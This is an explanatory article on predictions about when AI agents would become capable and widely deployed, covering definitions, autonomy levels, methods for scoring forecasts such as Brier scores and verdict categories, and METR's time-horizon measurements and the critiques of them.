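# Forecasts of when autonomous AI agents would become capable and widely used, scored against the record to December 2026

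## What an AI agent is and what the forecasts were about

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with limited human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Researchers were already arguing about "software agents" in the mid-1990s, long before these models existed, and people have been predicting ever since when such systems would work and when the public would use them. Comparing those predictions with events up to December 2026 requires care, because forecasters have defined "agent" differently and used different criteria for when agents had arrived.

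An AI agent carries out steps that a chatbot leaves to the user. If a traveller asks a chatbot for a long weekend in Lisbon, it returns an itinerary, perhaps with sensible flights. The traveller then has to book on the airline's site, and choose again if the fare has gone up. An agent given the same request also does the booking. It searches live fares, fills in the form, pays, and searches again if the fare disappears.

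On 12 November 2026 four companies, including Mastercard and the travel-technology firm Travelport, announced that an agent had bought a real airline ticket this way. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the agent fetched live offers from a large airline, the user approved the exact booking and price, and the agent paid with a token in place of the card number. The payment would not have gone through if the charge had differed from what the user approved. The purchase was a demonstration, and the companies did not name the airline or give a launch date.

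Agents also pose different risks from chatbots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, points out that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it through a person who acts on their output.

### The loop

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. To make an agent of it, developers add a scaffold: the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out how this works in Codex, the company's programming agent. With a flight in place of a programming task, it goes like this:

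1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call (a fare search, a browser, a payment service) and the user's goal, say a return flight to Lisbon on Thursday for under €300.
2. The model takes in the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, here a fare search for Thursday.
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the end of the prompt: eleven flights, two of them under €300.
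4. The longer prompt goes back to the model, which asks for the next action, perhaps a look at the baggage rules. Steps 2 to 4 repeat as often as necessary.
5. The loop stops when the model produces a message and no tool call. The message may report a booking, or it may be a question, for instance whether a 6 a.m. departure is acceptable.

Developers also commonly add a hard stop, such as a maximum number of turns round the loop, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

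The loop is most useful when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of Claude filing receipts after a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. A fixed script would fail at that point or submit the same receipt again.

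In Codex, the model keeps no memory between steps, so each step starts from the whole record so far. That record keeps growing, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may exceed the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the record with a shorter version. This can drop details that matter later, so a long task may be harder than a short one even if no single step is harder.

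Bolin calls the software around the model a "harness", while Anthropic uses that word only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment separately. The agent's behaviour depends on all of these, so the same model can make a useful agent in one product and a useless one in another. A forecast about models can therefore come true or fail because of software that the forecaster never mentioned.

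### How much the word covers

The programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", writes that the term has frustrated AI researchers since at least the 1990s. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions. IBM's, one of the broadest, covered software that carries out operations for a user or another program "with some degree of independence or autonomy". Franklin and Graesser wondered whether this would include a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month.

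Under their own definition, an agent is a system that keeps sensing and acting in its environment, follows its own agenda, and by its actions changes what it will sense later. The payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change its next input, and it runs once and then waits for somebody to call it again. They acknowledged that a thermostat does qualify.

Some of Anthropic's customers use a strict definition of "agent", reserving the word for fully autonomous systems that work independently over extended periods. Anthropic itself calls a system an agent if the model directs its own process and use of tools, and a "workflow" if programmers set the path in advance. An airline's assistant that always asks for a date, runs a search and offers the cheapest seat is a workflow, even if a model writes all of its messages.

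Anthropic later used a looser definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its study of how customers use its models, counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. Anthropic chose this definition because it can see the individual tool calls that customers' systems make, but little of how those systems work inside. The airline's assistant would now count as an agent. Any figure for the number of agents in use depends heavily on which definition is used.

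Autonomy can be graded on a scale rather than as yes or no. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. Its running example is a research report, but the levels also apply to arranging a trip.

| Level | The user's role | Booking a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests search terms or summarises fare rules on request |
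| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the work; the user can take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks about preferences; the user gives feedback but cannot take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses flight and hotel, and returns only for a password, an obstacle or a signature on the payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything; the user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

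The ticket purchase of November 2026 is near level 4, because the agent waited for the user's approval before paying. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a limited agent that works through simple calculations unsupervised ranks above a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. A forecast of "fully autonomous agents by 2026" could therefore fail merely because companies preferred to require user approval.

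Some scales use "agent" only for their highest level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes one in which "AI as an agent" means full autonomy, but notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), found goal-directed behaviour in all seven of the leading definitions they compared. The definition at the head of this section also requires an agent to take many steps and choose its actions. It excludes the thermostat, the payroll program and the fixed workflow, but includes the agent that asks for approval before making a payment.

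### Four events that forecasts run together

Suppose that everyone agreed on the word. "Agents will arrive by 2025" could still refer to four different events, each with its own date.

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time under test. For example, an agent that successfully buys a ticket once has shown that it can buy tickets. But AI systems often perform impressively in controlled settings and less well in real conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

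Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when someone repeats the task or changes it slightly, for example with a different airline, a passenger with two surnames, or a fare that disappears at the payment page. It is harder to achieve on long tasks because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, then it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real agents catch and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed, but it does explain how a system can do very well in a demonstration and still fail often enough at work to be a nuisance.

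Deployment means how many people and organisations use agents for real work, and how much. It depends on people other than the developers. Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that by late September 2026 Booking.com had an agent called Lola that could book trips. Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that by mid-November United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers. The ban limits deployment but is not evidence that agents cannot buy tickets.

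Habit and limited trust also hold back deployment. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, gave it less autonomy than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". In late 2025 the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew smoothly, rather than jumping with each new model as one would expect if they depended on capability alone. Counting agents is also awkward. Willison quotes Boris Mann's complaint that the phrase "11 AI agents" is as meaningless as "11 browser tabs".

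Agents often become reliable before they are deployed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uncertainty about their reliability among the barriers to adoption. But deployment can come first where mistakes are easy to catch. Programmers can run automated tests on an agent's code and discard what fails, so an agent that is wrong fairly often may still be useful to them, whereas buying the wrong plane ticket would cost more money.

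The fourth event, economic effect, is a change in output, working time or employment that someone can trace to agents. Its timing is the hardest to determine. If travellers use AI agents to book their trips, travel agencies may cut staff, the same staff may handle more trips, or each traveller may save half an hour that doesn't show up in any statistics. A forecaster can correctly predict the month when agents become capable and still be wrong by years about their economic effect.

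### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest forecast is a claim that an event will happen by a given date, for example that agents will book most business travel by the end of 2027. It includes no degree of confidence, so readers can't tell whether the forecaster is nearly certain or trying to sell something.

Some forecasts state the probability that something will happen by a given date. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers how probable it is that people will learn to build a certain kind of powerful, planning AI system by 2070. A single forecast of this kind is hard to prove wrong, since an event with a 30% chance does happen three times in ten. Scoring rules can be used to evaluate a large set of them.

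Trends and scenarios make up the third kind. A trend forecast takes a measured rate of change and assumes it will continue. For agents, the usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is predicted to finish with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that trend, a horizon of *H*₀ today would become *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/7) after *t* months. Going from half-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks requires four doublings, which would take 28 months at that rate, or 16 months if the horizon doubled every four months.

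A scenario is a dated story about how events might unfold. It is the most vivid of these forms, but also the hardest to hold a writer accountable for, because the writer may think it plausible without thinking it likely.

### Why the dates matter to AI safety

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern systems that pursue goals. Carlsmith reasons that a sufficiently capable planner would have an incentive to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. To count as a planner in his sense, a system must carry out its plans as well as write them; his example is a trip from New York to San Francisco. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes AI that explains the world and pursues no goals. How soon such arguments apply to real systems therefore depends partly on when capable agents arrive. Carlsmith also sets two further conditions, neither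 of which an agent meets by booking flights well: the system must outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or military strategy, and it must understand what gaining power would bring.

### The forecasts in rough order of time

- Before 2020: the hopes for software that would learn people's preferences and act on their behalf, most of them older than any language model that could do so.
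- 2023: the predictions that followed AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop of the kind described above.
- Late 2024 and 2025: the AI industry's claim that 2025 would be the year of agents.
- Across much of the period: surveys of AI researchers, and forecasting platforms on which people state probabilities and revise them.
- Mostly from 2025 onwards: extrapolations of the time-horizon trend, and scenarios, some of which run well past December 2026.

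## Turning a prediction about agents into one that can be scored

If somebody predicts that agents will book most business travel by the end of 2027, two fair-minded people could still disagree in January 2028 about whether the prediction came true. One might count trips and the other spending, or one might require the agent to pay for the ticket unaided while the other accepts a final click by a human. Scoring a forecast consists largely of answering such questions, and the grader has to answer them before looking at the outcome.

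### Record the exact words

The grader first records the forecaster's exact words, the date, the deadline, and what the forecaster stood to gain from the prediction. Quotations are often unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. This is one of the most famous failed predictions in AI, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources, reports that Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The journalist also misspelled the name of the robot in the story and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

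People probably still repeat the quotation because it was so wrong. A collection of well-known quotations will contain too many spectacular failures and too few cautious forecasts. Scoring whole batches, such as every prediction in a report or every question in a survey, avoids this. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) graded a batch of dated predictions he had made a year earlier. He left the original post unedited and planned to repeat the exercise every January for 32 years.

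A batch of predictions can still be skewed toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons to expect people to publish early dates for human-level AI more often than late ones. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't hold. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who choose to work on a technology are likely to be optimistic about it, and a company that sells agents has an obvious reason to say they will work soon. None of this makes a prediction false, so it should not affect the grade, but predictions from people who were selling agents can later be compared with those from people who weren't.

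A deadline such as "by 2025" could mean the first day of the year or the last. Treating it as 31 December gives the forecaster the benefit of the doubt.

### Choose the event and fix the test

The grader then decides whether the prediction concerns capability, reliability, deployment or economic effect. Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon then turned to economics and predicted that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. Simon's claim about capability was bold and his claim about deployment much milder, so they need separate grades.

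The prediction about business travel is about deployment, so a demonstration in which an agent buys one ticket doesn't count towards it. To be scored, the prediction needs a threshold, a population and a source of data. One usable version is that agents will choose and pay for more than half of the air tickets that US companies buy in December 2027, according to a named survey of corporate travel managers. Changing "US companies" to "US software companies" would probably make the prediction much easier to meet.

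The website AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 that included a question on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair real software. For that question, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, accepted only scores from a single attempt at each task. They therefore rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, which they understood to be the best of five attempts.

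A test tends to change to fit what happened unless someone fixes it in advance. The usual sign is a condition that appears in the grading but not in the forecast. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the scorecard of an annual review of the field, counts as a hit a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of AI chips, but notes beside the verdict that the following year's report broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". One safeguard is to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an essay of the same name, does.

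Some claims cannot be scored as written because no outcome would prove them wrong. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year, a statement that fits either outcome. "Could", "begin to" and "increasingly" have the same effect. A grader can replace "may" with "will" and score the result, but should tell readers about the substitution.

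### Write a strict and a lenient reading

Even careful wording can be ambiguous, so the grader writes down the strictest and most generous readings that a reasonable person could accept. For business travel, the strict reading might require the agent to buy the ticket without asking, while the generous one might let a human approve the purchase. If both readings lead to the same verdict, the ambiguity doesn't affect the score. Otherwise, the grader should give both verdicts or say which reading the verdict is based on.

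A 2025 prediction in the State of AI Report was that agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery, from hypothesis to finished paper. Several groups reported discoveries within the year, but there was no broad agreement that they were significant, and the official grade was "partial". Whether the prediction came true depends on whether any new finding counts as meaningful or other scientists have to agree that it is.

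The choice of grader can matter even more. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil assessed 108 predictions for 2009 from one of his own books and judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), two groups of volunteers graded predictions from the same book. True or weakly true ratings made up 42% of one group's assessments and 30% of the other's. Slightly more than 10% were impossible to decide.

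The volunteers worked from a list of 172 predictions, where Kurzweil had counted 108, so the percentages don't describe quite the same thing. Two of the 172 were that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true. If they had counted as a single prediction, it would have been wrong.

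### Give a verdict

A claim with a date but no probability can receive one of five verdicts. The examples below come from the AI Digest survey and the State of AI Report.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The event came by the date | OpenAI will rate a model at least "Medium" for autonomy by the end of 2025 |
| Premature | The date passed first | Within a year of autumn 2025, a major retailer will report over 5% of online sales from purchases by agents |
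| Overtaken | The event came well before the date | The earliest median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, which o3 beat before the end of 2024 |
| Open | The date has not passed | By the 2027 report, Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for agents' purchases |
| Unscorable | The wording cannot be tested | "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI |

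A prediction can miss its deadline and still come true later. The 2023 State of AI Report included a prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This happened, but only after the deadline.

A forecast that sets only a deadline is met if the event comes early. "Overtaken" applies to forecasts that give an expected date for the event or rule it out before a given date. A sensible threshold for "overtaken" is that the event came at least a year before that date.

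Early tallies are skewed because some predictions are still open. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026 but cannot fail until 2030, so the first results contain too many successes. Early results also come mostly from short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that when the organisers of a large 2022 forecasting tournament assessed its accuracy, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, all of them short-term.

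### Score probabilities

If a forecaster states a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is each stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

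One question in the AI Digest survey was whether OpenAI would report a model with a Medium or higher autonomy risk, before adding safeguards, by the end of 2025. OpenAI then rated its models' autonomy risk as Low. The median forecast was 65%. Early in 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported that o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium, so the forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. If OpenAI had kept the rating at Low all year, the score would have been 0.65² = 0.4225. OpenAI added that o3-mini still did poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research, so a good score on this question is not evidence of foresight about useful agents.

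The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The expected score's derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest when *q* = *p*. Someone who believes an event is 65% likely can expect a score of 0.2275 by forecasting 65% and 0.35 by forecasting 100%. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score. On his version, the 65% forecast would score 0.245 if the event happened, so it helps to check which version a published score uses.

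One forecast is too few to judge anybody by. Two similar questions in the survey, about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological and nuclear threats, had median forecasts of 60% and 30%. Both events happened, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, so the average score over the three questions is 0.2575, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. But OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the 30% question as ambiguous. Without that question, the average would have been 0.14, so whether the group looks skilled depends on how the grader treats it.

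Pooling forecasts also makes a group look more accurate than its members are on average. If two people say 40% and 90% and the event happens, their average forecast of 65% gets a Brier score of 0.1225 (lower is better), but their individual scores average 0.185.

### Score numbers and ranges

The simplest way to score a forecast of a quantity is to divide it by the outcome. OSWorld tests whether agents can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median forecast in the survey for the best score by the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual best score was 72.6%. The ratio is 0.83, so the forecast was 17% below the actual score.

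The ratio is awkward for percentages because it depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The same forecasters expected agents to fail at 40% of the tasks, and the agents failed at 27.4%, a ratio of 1.46. For predictions about reliability, the failure rate is often the better choice, because an improvement from 98% to 99% looks small but halves the number of mistakes.

Some forecasters also give a range, such as an 80% interval, which they think has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Over many questions, about 80% of these intervals should contain the outcome. If far fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident. In the survey, 86% of the intervals for OSWorld contained the result, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue did. The grader should also check how wide the intervals are, since a range from 0% to 100% would always contain the OSWorld score.

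### Score the speed of a scenario

A scenario makes many claims at once, and readers mostly want to know whether events are moving faster or slower than it predicted. One can measure this by dividing the time the scenario allowed for reaching today's level by the time that has actually passed.

A scenario might have agents start with 2% of airline bookings and double their share every six months, reaching 8% after a year. If the real share after a year is 4%, which the scenario reached in six months, progress is running at half the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after its start would happen after four. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) used a measure of this kind and put progress at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario.

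The result depends on the units. In the booking example, comparing percentage points gives a gain of two against the scenario's six, or one-third speed. The result also depends on the mix of indicators, because a simple average gives the most weight to whichever topic has the most numbers in the scenario. If events take an entirely different direction, no single speed describes them, and the claims need separate verdicts.

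### Compare with a baseline

A score means little unless it is compared with what a forecaster with no particular insight would have scored. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The ten forecasts therefore contained useful information about when it would rain.

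Two baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues", suit most predictions about agents. When the survey ran, the highest known OSWorld score was 24.5%. A "no change" forecast would have missed the eventual score of 72.6% by 48 points, while the median forecast missed it by less than 13.

The trend is a harder baseline to beat. The best score had doubled in eight months, from about 12% in April 2024. A straight line through those two points gives roughly 43% at the end of 2025, and the forecasters came much closer to the actual score than that. Continued doubling every eight months gives about 69%, which was closer than their forecast. Two points are weak evidence for either curve, and Epoch AI notes that a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. A grader who picks the curve afterwards can make the forecasters look good or bad, so the baseline should also be set in advance.

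*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Extrapolation is a useful baseline partly because anyone who claims to foresee a breakthrough or a plateau ought to outperform it.

Forecasters can beat a baseline and still share a systematic error. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and people with strong forecasting records both did much better in the 2022 tournament than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

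### How grading rules move a result

Each annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's report grades them as hits, partials or misses. The predictions cover AI in general, and only a few concern agents. The State of AI Report (2026) gives the results for 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024: 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The success rate is 53% if only full hits count and 59% if partials get half credit.

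The rule for scoring partials matters far more for the ten predictions from 2025, which produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. They score 20% if only full hits count, which suggests that the forecasters' accuracy collapsed, and 45% if partials get half credit, which suggests a poor year. Even the 20% could be bad luck. Forecasters with an independent 53% chance of being right on each prediction would get two or fewer hits out of ten about 4% of the time. Over eight yearly batches, the chance of at least one such year is roughly one in four.

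The graders were also generous with some of the hits. A 2021 prediction required a much smaller image-recognition model to match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, but the graders accepted one that reached 89.53%. They also counted a prediction about game-playing agents surpassing humans as a hit because two systems had made "progress in this direction". If those two and the chip-company prediction with the broadened wording were not counted as hits, the strict rate for the 59 would fall from 53% to 47%. Outsiders can make this correction only because the State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict.

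It also rejects a coin flip as the baseline because most of the predicted events were unlikely, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That is a fair point about many of them, but some of the hits were predictions that little would change, for instance that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position, or that global AI governance would make limited progress. A forecaster who always said "no change" would have got those right as well.

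## Measuring what agents can do and how reliably

Grading a forecast about agents requires knowing what agents could do on the date it covers. A single test rarely gives a long enough record, because agents soon solve nearly all of its tasks and the score stops rising. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, avoids this problem by estimating each agent's time horizon, a measure that many forecasts of agents' progress now use. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

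### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes eight hours.

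The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made over 800 attempts and spent 2,529 hours on them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so two successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR leaves out the failed attempts. For 21 tasks it had no human times, and researchers estimated the length.
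2. Each agent, meaning a model and its scaffold, attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR later used six. Each run counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). The fit chooses *h* and *β* for each agent, and a larger *β* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer.
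4. The horizons come from the curve. When *t* = *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 80% gives a horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

Two agents can have the same 50% horizon and very different 80% horizons. If *h* is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when *β* is 1 and seven and a half minutes when *β* is 0.5.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed also started each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. On some real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore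 take somebody who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes.

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault reveals the next.

### From two seconds to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
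|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
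| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 (result published in November) | about a working week | – |

These figures come from several versions of the test. The GPT-2 result is from the original study. The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 are estimates that METR published in January 2026, after enlarging the set to 228 tasks. Some estimates changed substantially in that update. GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised tasks and chance variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new software for running the tests.

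METR has also had to correct its statistics. On 20 February 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. On 3 March it fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. By April the figure for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A forecast of "at least 13 hours by the end of February" would have counted as correct for eleven days and then as wrong, although the model had not changed.

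By then the test was running out of hard tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any it has attempted, so the estimate from the fitted curve is a guess. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

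On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the scale is less exact at the top.

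METR has also shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR reported 131 days, or 4.3 months, in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November. At these rates, the horizon would grow by factors of about 3.3, 7 and 10 in a year, respectively.

These three figures differ partly because they cover different periods, so they are not successive revisions of one number. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025, and METR's January estimate for the whole period from 2019 was still 196 days. The 4.3-month figure covers only models released since 2023, and starting in 2024 gives an even shorter doubling time of 89 days. The choice of tasks also affects the result, since the old set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. Press reports have confused these figures. Newsroom America's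 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gave the original trend as a doubling every four months. A forecast that "the METR trend" will continue could mean growth of anywhere from threefold to tenfold a year, so forecasters should specify the rate they mean.

The record also has gaps, because METR tests only some models. In August 2026 it still had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both already public. The first tested model to pass a threshold may therefore not be the first model capable of passing it.

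Part of the growth came from agents learning to recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The tasks o1 failed were harder, though, because it had solved many of the ones GPT-4 couldn't.

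### What the statistical criticisms change

METR's fitted curve rests on the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a technique from school examinations that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together. Two-minute tasks were about as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose more or less as METR assumes.

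Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. The horizons of models from around the time of GPT-4 are the least trustworthy, and some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for them fall outside METR's confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise, which is a feature of the data.

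The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. If METR's timings were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, giving Opus 4.6 a range of about 5 to 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

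At a doubling time of 4.3 months, an error of that kind, by a factor of 2.3, shifts dates by only about five months. A forecast that a given horizon would arrive in a given year would therefore usually be scored the same way. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the doubling time itself. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. The published data aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

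Others have objected that there are too few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR's later additions make this harder but do not rule it out.

*WeirdML time horizons* applied METR's method to a separate set of machine-learning problems, using language models' estimates of how long a human researcher would need. The horizon doubled every 4.8 months between GPT-4 in June 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, close to METR's rate for the same years. Its horizon for Opus 4.6 was much longer, at about 38 hours compared with METR's 12. Estimates by language models are a weak substitute for timing people, but the similar growth rate on different tasks suggests that METR's trend is not just a result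 of which tasks it chose.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that, unlike the Celsius scale, no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size. If so, "AI improved tenfold this year" has no definite meaning, even if the time horizon grew tenfold. This is a good reason to distrust slogans about exponential progress. It matters much less for a forecast that an agent will reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours on a named set of tasks, because a grader can check that without knowing how much "better" such an agent is.

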